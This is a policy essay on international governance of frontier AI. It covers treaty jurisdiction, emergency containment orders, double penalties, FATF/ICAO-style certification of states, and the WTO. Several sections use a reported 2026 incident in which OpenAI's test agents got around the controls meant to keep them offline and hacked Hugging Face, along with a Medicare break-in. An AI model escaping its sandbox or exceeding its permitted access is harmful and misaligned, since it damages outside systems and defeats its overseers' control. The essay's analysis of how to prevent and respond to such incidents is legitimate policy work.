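When authority is divided by task, each body has a different job, so none needs to take over a case from another. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would judge the risk and states would handle enforcement.

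The institutes, government bodies that test models, would set a compute threshold. Developers of models above it would have to let public evaluators examine the models' inner workings periodically during development. The institutes would have to be convinced that a model posed no unacceptable risk. If they decided it did, member states would have to make sure the developer paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and Scholefield and colleagues say it would be effective only if both the United States and China took part.

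The paper's summary gives the network "authority to pause development", but the detailed terms give states "ultimate responsibility" for enforcing a pause. The network's decision would therefore oblige state A's government to order the developer to pause. This is easier for states to accept than direct orders from abroad, but C would have no remedy if A ignored the decision, unless the treaty added one.

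Scholefield and colleagues say that institutes would probably need to recognise each other's results, because an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country. C's institute might therefore have to rely on tests by A's institute, even if it suspected A of protecting its own company. Institutes would often disagree, since the UK's institute has said that evaluations can't currently certify a system as safe, but Scholefield and colleagues don't say what would happen when they did.

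If a pause needed every institute's agreement, A could block any pause of its own developer. If one institute were enough, a rival government could use its institute to slow a competitor down. A better rule might let a third of the institutes impose a two-week pause and require a majority to extend it. In a network of nine, three institutes could pause a run and five could extend the pause.

### What "unwilling or unable" would mean for an AI regulator

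The ICC's definition of inability would be too narrow for AI. A rich country may have excellent courts but only four officials who can test a frontier model. It would probably still count as able, because its judicial system hasn't collapsed.

An AI treaty should make jurisdiction depend on whether the national regulator can oversee the model in question. The regulator would need evaluators, computing power, access to the model without its usual safeguards, and the legal power to order a pause. It might be able to oversee one model but not another, so the authority should assess each case separately. The authority could also lend evaluators to a regulator that lacked them and leave the decision with the state. If the regulator turned down the help and still couldn't test the model, the authority could take over.

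Unwillingness is harder to prove. A's government may want its national champion to win, and ministers may say so openly, but that doesn't show that the regulator closed an inquiry to protect the company. Evaluators may honestly believe that a model is safe, especially if they used to work with the people who built it.

The treaty could therefore list failures that outsiders can check. The authority might presume that a regulator was unwilling if a minister overruled the regulator's evaluators without giving technical reasons, or if the regulator closed a case without reading the agent's logs. A long delay would count more heavily if the developer released the model in the meantime. The state could still rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the logs didn't exist.

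Even with clear tests, officials at the authority may hesitate to call a powerful government unwilling, because it sounds like an accusation of bad faith. The EU's takeover rule avoids some of this awkwardness because the Commission can justify taking a case by saying that it raises a new issue or needs a common answer.

### The Hugging Face attack and the time limits

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models when the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and says the models were running with reduced safeguards. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part.

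The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI, after an internal investigation, asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible and published its first statement the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

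If the authority had given notice on the day of Hugging Face's disclosure, the existing time limits would have ended on these dates:

| Step | Length | End date |
|---|---|---|
| EU: consultation on urgent measures | 7 days | July 23 |
| EU: warning before a national order | 30 days | August 15 |
| ICC: a state claims the case | One month | August 16 |
| Yugoslavia tribunal: a state complies with a request | 60 days | September 14 |
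| EU: authorities allocate the case | Usually two months | September 16 |
| ICC: review of a deferral made on August 16 | Six months | February 16, 2027 |

Under the ICC's rule, a state could have claimed the case as late as 36 days after the attack began. By then OpenAI had presented its own account at a security conference. The ICC designed its limits for prosecutions that can take years, so they are reasonable enough for war crimes but far too long for an agent that might break into something else the next day.

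The limits look better if they start running earlier. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the attack. If OpenAI had reported it by May 11, a state's month to claim the case would have ended on June 11, leaving another month before the attack. But OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A duty to report such signs would therefore achieve little unless developers also had to look for them.

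The early warnings also matter when the authority judges whether a state's inquiry is genuine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events from July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A report limited to that week couldn't fully explain why nobody acted in May or June. A government shouldn't be able to claim a case based on an inquiry if the developer chose the period it covers.

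### An emergency interim power

The authority and the national regulator each need some power to act before anyone has settled whose case it is. The ICC's power to preserve evidence would help, but it doesn't stop further harm. EU competition law goes further by letting both the Commission and national authorities order interim measures. The Commission can do so if competition is at risk of serious and irreparable damage and a first look at the evidence suggests an infringement. But it must first consult representatives of the national authorities, usually with seven days' notice. That would have been too slow for the attack on Hugging Face, which was over in three days.

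For AI, the treaty could allow two kinds of emergency order. The first, a preservation order, would require companies to keep logs, messages and copies of the model. It would have to cover a group of companies, such as every developer testing hacking agents at the time, because an order issued on July 16 could hardly have named OpenAI. Keeping records is cheap, so this order could last 60 days, longer than the month a state has to claim the case.

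A containment order would cut agents off from the internet or pause certain tests. It burdens developers more, so it should be shorter, but 72 hours would be too short. An order issued to the same group of developers on July 16 would have lapsed on July 19, a day before OpenAI found the connection. Seven days would have been enough. A small independent panel would decide on any extension. The authority and the national regulator could each issue either kind of order, and whichever ended up with the case would receive the evidence.

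False alarms would be expensive if the order stopped all training. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each. A week's pause would waste:

100,000 × $2 × 24 × 7 = $33.6 million

An order that stopped only the tests of hacking agents would waste much less. The treaty should therefore require officials to try the narrowest effective order first and to publish their reasons afterwards.

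An emergency order would not have stopped the July attack, because the attack was over before Hugging Face disclosed it. But OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. A standing rule requiring developers to use comparable guardrails in their internal tests would probably have done more good than an emergency order, however quickly a regulator issued it.

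### When one regulator permits what the other forbids

If a state's regulator permits a training run and the international authority forbids it, the developer can obey both by not training, because a permit doesn't oblige anyone to use it. The simplest rule is that the stricter decision prevails.

EU competition law uses this rule only in part. National authorities can apply stricter national law to what one company does on its own. But they can't use national competition law to ban an agreement between companies that affects trade between member states and is lawful under EU competition rules. Companies trading across the EU need a single answer on whether their contracts are lawful. The case for a single answer is weaker for a dangerous training run, because wrongly permitting it could harm people in every country, while wrongly banning it would mostly delay the developer and cost it money.

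Without a rule that the stricter decision prevails, the outcome depends on how the treaty allocates cases. Under complementarity, State A could argue that it had already dealt with the matter by granting the permit, and the authority would have to show that A was unwilling or unable to regulate properly. If the treaty also copied the ICC's rule on challenges, the authority would have to suspend its inquiry while the developer continued training. If the dispute lasted 60 days and the training run 90, the run would be two-thirds complete before anyone ruled on it.

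Under a primacy rule, the authority could demand the case from State A, but A might take 60 days to respond. Under a takeover rule, A would lose its power to decide as soon as the authority opened proceedings, although the treaty should also suspend the existing permit. If the authority judged risk and A enforced its decisions, A would have to stop the training run or break the treaty.

If the authority thinks that training itself is dangerous, the developer should save its progress and stop until the dispute is resolved. If the authority objects only to tests or release, training could continue during the dispute as long as the model has no access to tools or the internet. The conflict is easier to resolve when the authority permits a run that A forbids. A's ban should stand on A's territory, though the developer might move the run to B.

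Some orders are impossible to obey together, such as A's order to delete the agent and the authority's order to keep it. The developer should then follow the order whose effects are reversible. Here that means keeping the agent, because the developer can delete an offline copy later but can't restore one it has destroyed.

### Two penalties for one breach

A state and the authority could also agree that a developer broke the rules and both fine it. If each can fine up to 3% of turnover, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €1.2 billion, twice the maximum that either intended.

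Criminal courts usually deal with this by banning a second trial. Once the ICC has convicted or acquitted someone, no other court may try that person for the same crime. The ICC can't retry someone for the same conduct after a national trial, unless that trial was meant to shield the person or lacked independence in a way that was inconsistent with bringing them to justice. Tadić argued before the Yugoslavia tribunal that his case belonged in Germany because proceedings had started there. The tribunal rejected this argument, and Beane explains that the German court hadn't yet reached a judgment.

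A complete ban on second fines would let a government protect a domestic developer by fining it €1 million for a very serious breach, which would prevent the authority from imposing an adequate fine. The treaty could make an exception for sham penalties, but the government and the authority would then argue about whether €1 million, or €50 million, was a sham.

Subtracting the earlier fine from the later one would be simpler. In 1969 the European Court of Justice took a similar approach to cartels, ruling that an authority must take account of an earlier penalty for the same conduct. If A fined the developer €200 million and the international authority thought €500 million was right, the international authority would collect the other €300 million. If A's fine was only €1 million, it would collect €499 million. The developer would always pay the higher of the two amounts, so a token fine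 from A wouldn't save it any money.

A rule against fining a developer twice for the same breach might tempt governments to fine first, since whoever does so keeps the money. The treaty could reduce this temptation by sharing the proceeds among the states that suffered harm. It should also define "same breach" narrowly. Failing to isolate an agent and failing to report its escape are different breaches, so a developer could fairly pay a fine for each.

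### Who is responsible when power is shared

Sharing power can make it harder to say who failed. After a break-in, A's regulator might say it had left the case to the authority, while the authority might say A had never handed it over. The developer could delay both inquiries by telling each body that it was waiting for the other. If the authority had exclusive jurisdiction, C would at least know which body was responsible.

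The EU's competition network offers a reasonable way to assign responsibility when authorities share power. Under the Commission's 2004 notice, several authorities can work on a case in parallel and choose one to lead, but each stays fully responsible for due process in the cases it handles. The Commission has "the ultimate but not the sole responsibility" for developing policy and keeping decisions consistent. If a case moves to another authority, the authorities tell the company and the complainant. An AI treaty could add a shared register that always names one body as the holder of each case.

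This works well once an authority has opened a case. But the notice also lets each authority decide whether to investigate, so nobody is clearly responsible for a case that all of them ignore. This would be a serious gap for AI, since even Australia's own police didn't investigate the Medicare break-in.

Every incident report should therefore have a default owner. A's regulator could take the case when the report arrived, because it can reach the developer most easily. If it hadn't opened an inquiry within seven days, the case would pass automatically to the authority, which would have to investigate or publish its reasons for declining. C could then look up who was responsible on any day, though it would still depend on A to let the authority's investigators in.

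## Certifying states instead of supervising developers

Under certification of states, country A wouldn't have to let investigators in, because the international body would have no power over developers. The body would judge only whether A's laws and regulator were good enough, and other countries would restrict trade with A if they weren't. Governments have dealt with air safety and money laundering in roughly this way for decades.

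### The 2023 proposal

Trager, Harack and colleagues set out the most detailed plan of this kind for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify "jurisdictions", meaning places with their own laws. It would deal only with civilian AI, because they expect arms control to take much longer.

The IAIO would begin by writing minimum standards together with national regulators. In one version, every member would have to license three things:

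- any frontier model trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, with the developer reporting its plans in advance;
- any company that trains such models, which would have to show that its systems are secure;
- any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which would have to turn away unlicensed customers.

The two figures fit together fairly well. If each of 1,000 chips can do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and runs at 40% of its top speed, reaching the model threshold takes:

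10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A data centre too small to need a licence would therefore take at least a month to train a covered model. Splitting the run among several such centres would be faster, but the developer would still need licences for itself and for the model.

Each state would write the standards into its own law. The IAIO would then review the statutes and assess whether the state's regulator could reliably enforce them. A state that failed could ask for help and try again.

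Trade restrictions would enforce certification. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and they could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to those states. The IAIO could make both refusals a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading with an uncertified state would risk losing its own certificate. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major players could start the system and draw in others this way.

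Punishing a state that breaks an agreement usually hurts the punisher as well, so each government would rather leave it to the others. Making enforcement a condition of membership solves this common problem, because the restrictions would already be in every member's law and governments would have to act together to avoid applying them. Trager and colleagues admit that if a large market left, other members might drop their restrictions too.

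| Step | What the IAIO does | What the state keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Writes the minimum | A say in the drafting, and the right to be stricter |
| Making law | Nothing | The choice of statute, agency and penalties |
| Supervising developers | Nothing, unless the state asks | Licences, tests, inspections and fines |
| Examining the state | Judges the law and the regulator | Control over most of the evidence |
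| Restricting trade | Announces which states it has certified | Its own border controls, though it may have to use them |

Some small countries have nobody who can test a frontier model. The IAIO could monitor companies there at the government's request, and the government would keep the power to punish them. In Sarooshi's terms, the IAIO would be the state's agent.

The United States and China would probably do their own monitoring, and the plan encourages this. International staff with access to a leading laboratory might leak its methods, so Trager and colleagues want national regulators to act as a "firewall" between developers and the IAIO.

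### Standards and audits in aviation

Delegates from more than 50 countries met in Chicago in late 1944 to agree on rules for civil aviation. Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares, according to the newsletter Regroup Playbook, while the United States wanted open competition because it led the world in building aircraft. The delegates never settled this disagreement, and left access to each other's markets to deals between pairs of countries. But they agreed on technical matters such as weather reports and pilots' licences, and created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which began work in 1947.

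ICAO's standards now fill 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention. Its council can adopt a new standard by a two-thirds vote. A state that can't or won't follow a standard can opt out, but it must notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO tells the other members. Other states don't have to recognise pilots' licences or aircraft certificates issued under rules below ICAO's minimum.

Since 1999, ICAO has also audited how well its members oversee aviation. If auditors find that a state may be unable to oversee its airlines or airports properly, they can declare a "significant safety concern". ICAO can't ground planes, but other countries' regulators can keep them out. After ICAO's auditors found serious problems in Thailand in early 2015, Japan, South Korea and China stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also assesses foreign regulators. It downgraded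 Mexico in 2021, and Mexican airlines couldn't add American routes until it restored the rating in 2023.

Trager and colleagues count 41 civil aviation accidents worldwide in 1944 and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. ICAO is only partly responsible for the decline, because engines, radar and pilot training also improved greatly.

Regroup Playbook proposes an "ICAO for AI" that would follow the 1944 compromise closely and leave export controls and access to computing power to bilateral deals and smaller coalitions. Trager and colleagues would instead use those controls as the penalty for poor regulation. This would put more pressure on states but also bring back the kind of commercial dispute that the delegates in Chicago had to set aside.

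### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards for combating money laundering and terrorist financing, is a closer model. Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in Fortune (2026) that its approach suits AI better than nuclear arms control does. Private companies develop AI and compete across borders, as banks do, whereas states ran nuclear programmes. She concedes that the FATF is "far from perfect".

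The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, and it published its first 40 recommendations the next year. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. The recommendations are not a treaty, so countries adopt them through their own laws.

Countries check each other's work through mutual evaluation. Assessors, mostly officials from other countries, read the laws, then visit and interview regulators, police and banks. They give separate grades for the laws and for results, such as whether the country prosecutes money launderers. A country with serious weaknesses can go on a "grey list" while it carries out an agreed plan to fix them. The FATF puts the worst cases on a "black list" and tells its members to treat transactions with them as high-risk.

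Banks do much of the punishing of listed countries. A bank that mishandles a risky customer may face billions in fines and lose the partners it needs to clear dollar payments, so many banks stop dealing with those countries.

In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing cuts the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. Listed countries usually have other problems that deter investors, and these may account for some of the drop even though Kida and Paetzold tried to control for them.

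The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were also quicker to bring their laws on terrorist financing into line. According to FATF figures cited by Trager and colleagues, 76% of countries complied with the 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Trager and colleagues add that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen.

There is good evidence that some of this compliance exists only on paper. In 2022 the FATF reported that about half of the countries it had assessed had adequate laws for identifying the real owners of companies, but only 9% were effective at identifying them.

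Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this rule for their book *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants, they emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for clients, in more than 180 countries, and asked for a company whose owner would be hard to trace. Nearly half of the firms that replied didn't ask for proper identity documents, as the international standard requires. Firms in tax havens followed the rule more often than firms in rich countries, including the United States. Tax havens had faced years of threats of international blacklisting, so the pressure may well have worked, but mainly on small places.

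### The December 2026 version

Trager (2026) returned to the idea in *Foreign Affairs*, after a year in which several companies' agents had escaped and hacked into outside systems. He sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development for now, because China and the United States each believe they must stay ahead. He therefore proposes a standards body that governments could create with a summit or ministerial declaration, as the G7 did with the FATF.

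The body would publish standards, certify the countries that met them and name those that didn't, but it would not send inspectors into companies. A standard might require states to ban models that pose serious biological risks, or to make developers accept outside safety tests. Another might allow AI systems to build their successors only under strict supervision, with a way to stop them. Members could refuse to import AI products from badly regulated places, or to export chips, cloud computing or the most capable models to them.

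Trager also wants the body to receive data from the companies that supply computing power for frontier models, and to make agreements under which developers share information directly. The body would then know a little about what developers were doing but have no power to give them orders.

This version avoids most of the constitutional problems raised in *NRDC v. EPA*, because each standard would bind American companies only after Congress or a federal agency adopted it.

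Governments could found the body within months, but in its first year it would probably have standards and very few countries that it could honestly certify. Trager thinks they could build it that quickly, and he points out that the FATF adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001. But the FATF was twelve years old by then, and it hadn't published its first blacklist, which named 15 places, until June 2000, almost eleven years after the G7 created it. National laws take time as well, and the EU's AI Act came into force more than three years after the European Commission proposed it.

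### Reading the law and checking the supervision

Trager argues that adoption of the standards would be easy to verify. For example, the body could check whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents by reading American laws and executive orders, without visiting the companies.

Even this could be awkward in the United States, where California and New York have laws on incident reporting but there is no federal equivalent. The body could certify California separately, much as the FATF evaluates Hong Kong apart from the rest of China. But California has no power over exports, so it couldn't promise to withhold chips from uncertified countries.

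Judging the supervision itself is much harder. An assessor can count a regulator's staff and read its annual report. But to know whether the regulator tested a model properly, the assessor would need the test results and perhaps access to the model. The national "firewall" exists to keep these secret. It makes the plan acceptable to the leading states, but also makes it difficult to tell whether they are supervising their developers properly.

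The Boeing 737 MAX was a bad case of this in aviation. The FAA was among the most respected regulators in the world, but it had let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work, and it didn't fully understand the plane's new flight-control system. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An audit of American aviation law would hardly have revealed the problem. China was able to ground the plane on March 11, 2019, two days before the FAA did, because each state controls its own airspace. Certifying states would likewise leave governments free to refuse a model, even if A's regulator had approved it.

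Supporters of certification can reply that assessors could check results as well as laws. The 9% figure comes from the FATF's separate grades for results. The data that Trager and colleagues suggest using from cloud companies would help to catch a training run that a regulator had missed, though many developers own their data centres, and computing records don't show how well anyone tested a model. Trager and colleagues also suggest adopting the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of letting only a few staff see sensitive intelligence from member states and making them sign confidentiality agreements. They expect governments would still withhold some information.

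The body could also copy Findley and his colleagues by buying access to released models like any other customer and checking whether safeguards that a regulator had approved worked. It would need no power over developers, and the regulator wouldn't know which model it would test next. This would be a good check on public models but not on internal ones, such as the agent that broke into the Australian Medicare website.

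### Who would feel the trade restrictions

A small country that lost its certificate would quickly have trouble buying chips and selling AI products. The United States and China would be harder to pressure. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at about 5%. If the United States and China both stayed out, the members together would have at most a tenth of that capacity.

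The FATF is a poor precedent. Banks fear its lists largely because they need access to dollars, which the United States controls. With AI, the United States would be one of the states that others needed to pressure, and the FATF has not been good at pressuring it. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest possible grade for its rules on identifying the owners of companies, but the country stayed off the grey list.

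Export restrictions have already targeted China, with disputed results. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that Beijing responded to American chip controls by building up its own industry, and that within a year the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was making advanced chips for a Huawei phone. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a Hindustan Times opinion column, cites a Reuters report that tighter controls on chips and distillation noticeably slowed Chinese progress within weeks.

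These accounts are compatible, since a country can keep advancing at a slower pace. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the American lead so closely. Cutting China off might therefore double the gap, which would be a real setback for Beijing but probably not enough to make it accept foreign judgments on its regulators. The export restrictions would also need American participation, because without it the members could withhold many parts of the chip supply chain but not the leading models.

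Import restrictions are a better way to put pressure on American developers, which want customers everywhere. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to join EU members in requiring safety tests and independent audits for access to their combined markets. Carrying out the threat to deny access would be expensive, because members that refused to certify the United States would cut their own companies off from American models, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic did, but for longer and from more models.

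The broader import ban in the 2023 plan would also be hard to enforce. A customs officer couldn't tell whether a carmaker's engineers had used an uncertified model to write some of the car's software. It is also hard to stop people from downloading models with public weights, including many Chinese models. It would be more realistic to ban the sale of AI services from uncertified states and leave ordinary goods alone.

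Trager expects Beijing and Washington to join, especially if their trading partners do. The signs are mixed. Il Giornale's *Il freno d'emergenza dell'Ia* reports that President Trump rejected the idea of global rules at the Shenzhen summit but soon afterwards was open to "common guardrails" with China. China has announced an AI cooperation organisation with 38 countries, which Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* describes as focused on helping developing countries use the technology. If the organisation also began to set standards, each bloc could certify its own members and ignore the other's certifications.

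### Would trade law allow it?

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members from treating one country's goods worse than another's. But they allow restrictions that protect life, health or essential security interests, as long as the restrictions don't discriminate arbitrarily. Trager and colleagues think their plan would probably comply. They note that the rules on technical barriers favour international standards, which the IAIO would supply. WTO judges would also weigh the importance of the aim against the harm to trade, and ask whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available.

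A developer in an uncertified state might be more careful than its competitors abroad, and could argue that members should test its model instead of banning everything from its country.

The WTO has heard a similar argument about shrimp. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it hadn't certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's appeals judges accepted the ban's aim but ruled that the United States had applied it unfairly. The United States had expected other countries to copy its programme, negotiated seriously with only some of them, and turned away shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets from uncertified countries. It then agreed to accept programmes that worked about as well as its own, and in 2001 the judges upheld the revised ban.

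An AI certification system could do the same. It should accept different kinds of law that achieve similar results, invite every state to negotiate, and let a developer in an uncertified state sell a model that a certified regulator has tested. This exception would weaken the pressure on the developer's government but make the system fairer and easier to defend.

In practice the law may matter less than retaliation. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, so a government that loses a case can often leave it unresolved by appealing. A large state that lost its certificate might put tariffs on the members' exports instead of suing.

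### The three-state case under certification

Suppose A, B and C all have certificates. A's regulator licenses the developer and the model, while B's regulator licenses the data centre and makes sure the centre accepts only licensed customers. The IAIO has no contact with either company.

After the agent breaks into C's government system, C can disconnect its servers, ban the model at home and ask A's regulator to investigate. The IAIO can't order the developer to keep the agent's logs and has no right to read them. It can only ask whether A's regulator acted properly and, if not, reconsider A's certificate.

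Withdrawing the certificate would be a drastic response to a single break-in, since every AI company in A would lose customers because of one developer, so A's government might not take the threat seriously. The IAIO would do better with something like the FATF's grey list. It could, for example, give A six months to make developers report break-ins within 72 hours, and publish A's progress. C would still have to wait months for a better rule, and it would get no compensation for the damage already done.

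If A never joined, B would have to refuse the training run, and C would close its market to the developer. This might change the behaviour of a developer that depended on foreign computing power. But if A were the United States, the developer could train the model at home instead. C would give up the developer's products, and the agent could still break into its servers.

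## How oversight of developers differs from criminal law

After the break-in, state C's government may want someone punished, not only a better rule in state A months later. Punishment is mainly a matter for criminal law. Technical and civil oversight aims mainly to prevent harm, through licensing, testing, inspection, corrective orders and non-criminal penalties. A treaty that mixed the two would require states to give an authority more power than it needs to prevent accidents.

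| | Oversight | Criminal law | Effect on the authority's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Preventing harm | Punishing a wrong and deterring others | States can agree on tests without agreeing on guilt |
| Timing | Before, during and after training | After the act, often by years | Oversight needs standing power, while a referral can be enough for a trial |
| Who answers | The developer, usually a company | Often people only, as at the International Criminal Court (ICC) | Under oversight, no state has to hand over its citizens |
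| Fault | None for a corrective order, often negligence for a fine | Usually intent or knowledge | Oversight can deal with accidents |
| Proof | A reasonable concern for an order, more for a fine | Beyond reasonable doubt | Oversight orders come earlier and are wrong more often |
| Information | The developer must hand it over | The suspect may stay silent | The two need separate files |
| Who decides | Engineers and officials, with a court to review them | Judges | States have to trust foreign experts, or foreign judges |
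| Remedies | Repair, pause, withdrawal, fines | Prison, fines, forfeiture | A company has assets to act against, but prison requires an arrest |

The requirement to prove fault matters most when harm is accidental. The ICC normally convicts people only if they acted with intent and knowledge, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant its agent to break into Australia's Medicare website. An authority overseeing developers could order a developer to isolate its test agents without having to prove intent.

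Oversight also requires much less proof than criminal law. If evaluators think a model has a 30% chance of escaping from its test environment, they have a strong reason to pause the test, but nowhere near enough proof for a conviction. If they always pause at 30%, about seven in ten pauses will turn out to be unnecessary, so the authority's orders should be temporary and, unlike a prison sentence, easy to reverse.

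A state gives up more in one criminal case than in one inspection. Germany's constitution barred the extradition of Germans until parliament amended it in 2000, partly so that Germany could send suspects to the ICC. Membership figures also suggest that governments mind inspections less. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows inspections of private plants, has 193 members, including the United States, China and Russia. The ICC has a little over 120, and none of those three is a member. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because most governments had little use for chemical weapons, while any government with a large army may one day want to protect its soldiers from trial.

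Oversight can still take more power from a state over time than criminal law does. Many ICC members have never had a case before the court, whereas an AI authority would want records from every frontier developer for every large training run. A government with several such companies would repeatedly give up a little power, including some control over commercial secrets.

### What an AI treaty could borrow from the ICC

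Oscar Pearce argues in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, that the designers of an AI treaty should study the International Criminal Court closely. The article discusses the risk that an AI system far more capable than people could escape human control, and one proposed response, a moratorium on development above a certain scale. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes one such moratorium. Pearce assumes that states have already agreed on a moratorium and can verify compliance, and asks how they would enforce it.

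Such proposals usually draw on arms control. Pearce finds the comparison incomplete, because companies and individual researchers would do most of the work that a moratorium banned. He considers the ICC the leading example of an international body that enforces obligations on someone other than a state, and he would borrow from it in three areas:

- complementarity, so that negotiators wouldn't have to invent a system of jurisdiction from scratch;
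- the cooperation rules in Part 9 of the Rome Statute, because the data centres, developers and companies behind a violation may all be in different countries;
- the court's political history, especially the disputes over sovereignty, regional bias and legitimacy.

Pearce would not borrow the International Criminal Court (ICC) itself. The ICC tries only natural persons, while an AI treaty would mostly regulate corporations. The crimes it tries, such as genocide, are also far more heinous than exceeding the limits on AI development. Pearce thinks states are unlikely ever to put AI development under an international criminal court, and he notes that the ICC attracts frequent criticism even in its own field.

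Instead, he wants penalties like those in the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of €35 million or more for prohibited AI systems. Such penalties would help close what he calls the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole", in which a company does forbidden work in a lenient country and profits from it elsewhere. No national regulator can reasonably check what a company does in every country, so he concludes that developers need international oversight.

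Pearce is right to leave the criminal court out, but he moves on from arms control too quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention also regulates private companies through inspections and national law, without an international prosecutor. States could also close the loophole by keeping models trained in breach of the treaty off their markets, without borrowing from the ICC.

His example may also make criminal law look more useful than it would be for enforcing most AI rules. Someone who secretly trains a model with ten times the permitted compute knows he is breaking the limit, and prosecutors could prove it from electricity bills and training logs. It is much harder to say when an honest but poor safety test becomes a crime.

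The ICC can try only natural persons. France proposed at the 1998 Rome conference that the court also try organisations, but the proposal failed after other delegations objected, partly because many countries' own laws didn't recognise crimes by companies. Even if states added reckless AI development to the ICC's list of crimes, the court could imprison a chief executive but couldn't order the company to withdraw a model.

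### A court without police

Part 9 requires members to arrest and surrender suspects, search premises, question witnesses, hand over documents and freeze assets when the court asks. But the ICC has no police force. Its president, Tomoko Akane, told the UN in November 2025 that "arrest warrants cannot be executed without the cooperation of states", according to TRT World's *ICC urges member states to enforce arrest warrants for war criminals* (2025).

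Whether the International Criminal Court gets custody of a suspect depends heavily on the state that finds him. Italy and Germany are both members of the court and have the same legal duties, but they responded differently to two suspects from the same prison in Tripoli. Italian police arrested Osama Elmasry Njeem in Turin in January 2025, after the court's judges issued a warrant that month, but Italy released him within days and flew him home on a government plane. Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Key ICC Developments H1 2025* lists his case under failure to cooperate. Germany arrested Khaled El Hishri that July and handed him over to the court in December.

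Politics often decides whether states carry out the International Criminal Court's arrest warrants. The Philippines sent its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, to The Hague in March 2025, after his family had fallen out with his successor. Mongolia, a member of the court, welcomed Vladimir Putin in 2024 despite the warrant against him. Parliamentarians for Global Action reports that the court's deputy prosecutor visited Georgia in October 2025 to raise awareness of outstanding warrants over the 2008 war.

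The International Criminal Court opened in 2002 and reached its first verdict in 2012. By the end of 2025, it had convicted fewer than a dozen people of war crimes, crimes against humanity or genocide. One of them was Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a militia leader whose crimes in Darfur dated from 2003 and 2004. The court keeps most of its arrest warrants secret, so outsiders can't calculate what share of suspects it catches. The threat of a trial may also have deterred some crimes and led some states to hold trials themselves. But an authority with a record like this would be useless for stopping an AI agent.

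Prosecuting powerful people also exposes a court to retaliation. The American sanctions are one example, and Russia's arrest warrants for court officials, described in Human Rights Watch's *Briefing Note for the Twenty-Fourth Session* (2025), are another. An AI authority that tried to jail the head of a leading laboratory could expect similar treatment.

An authority that regulated companies would depend less on arrests than a criminal court does. A general wanted by a court can avoid arrest for twenty years by staying in a friendly country. But a developer that wants customers in a country needs contracts and payments there, and that country can block both without arresting anyone.

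### Why crash investigators don't assign blame

Air crash investigators in one country routinely get help from companies and officials in another. The investigators work under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which makes preventing accidents the only objective of an investigation. Any proceedings about blame or liability must be separate, according to ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015).

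A pilot who expects investigators to pass her words to a prosecutor will probably call a lawyer and say as little as possible, and another crew may then make the same mistake. Annex 13 therefore restricts investigators' use of witness statements and cockpit recordings to safety purposes, unless a competent authority in their country decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to current and future investigations.

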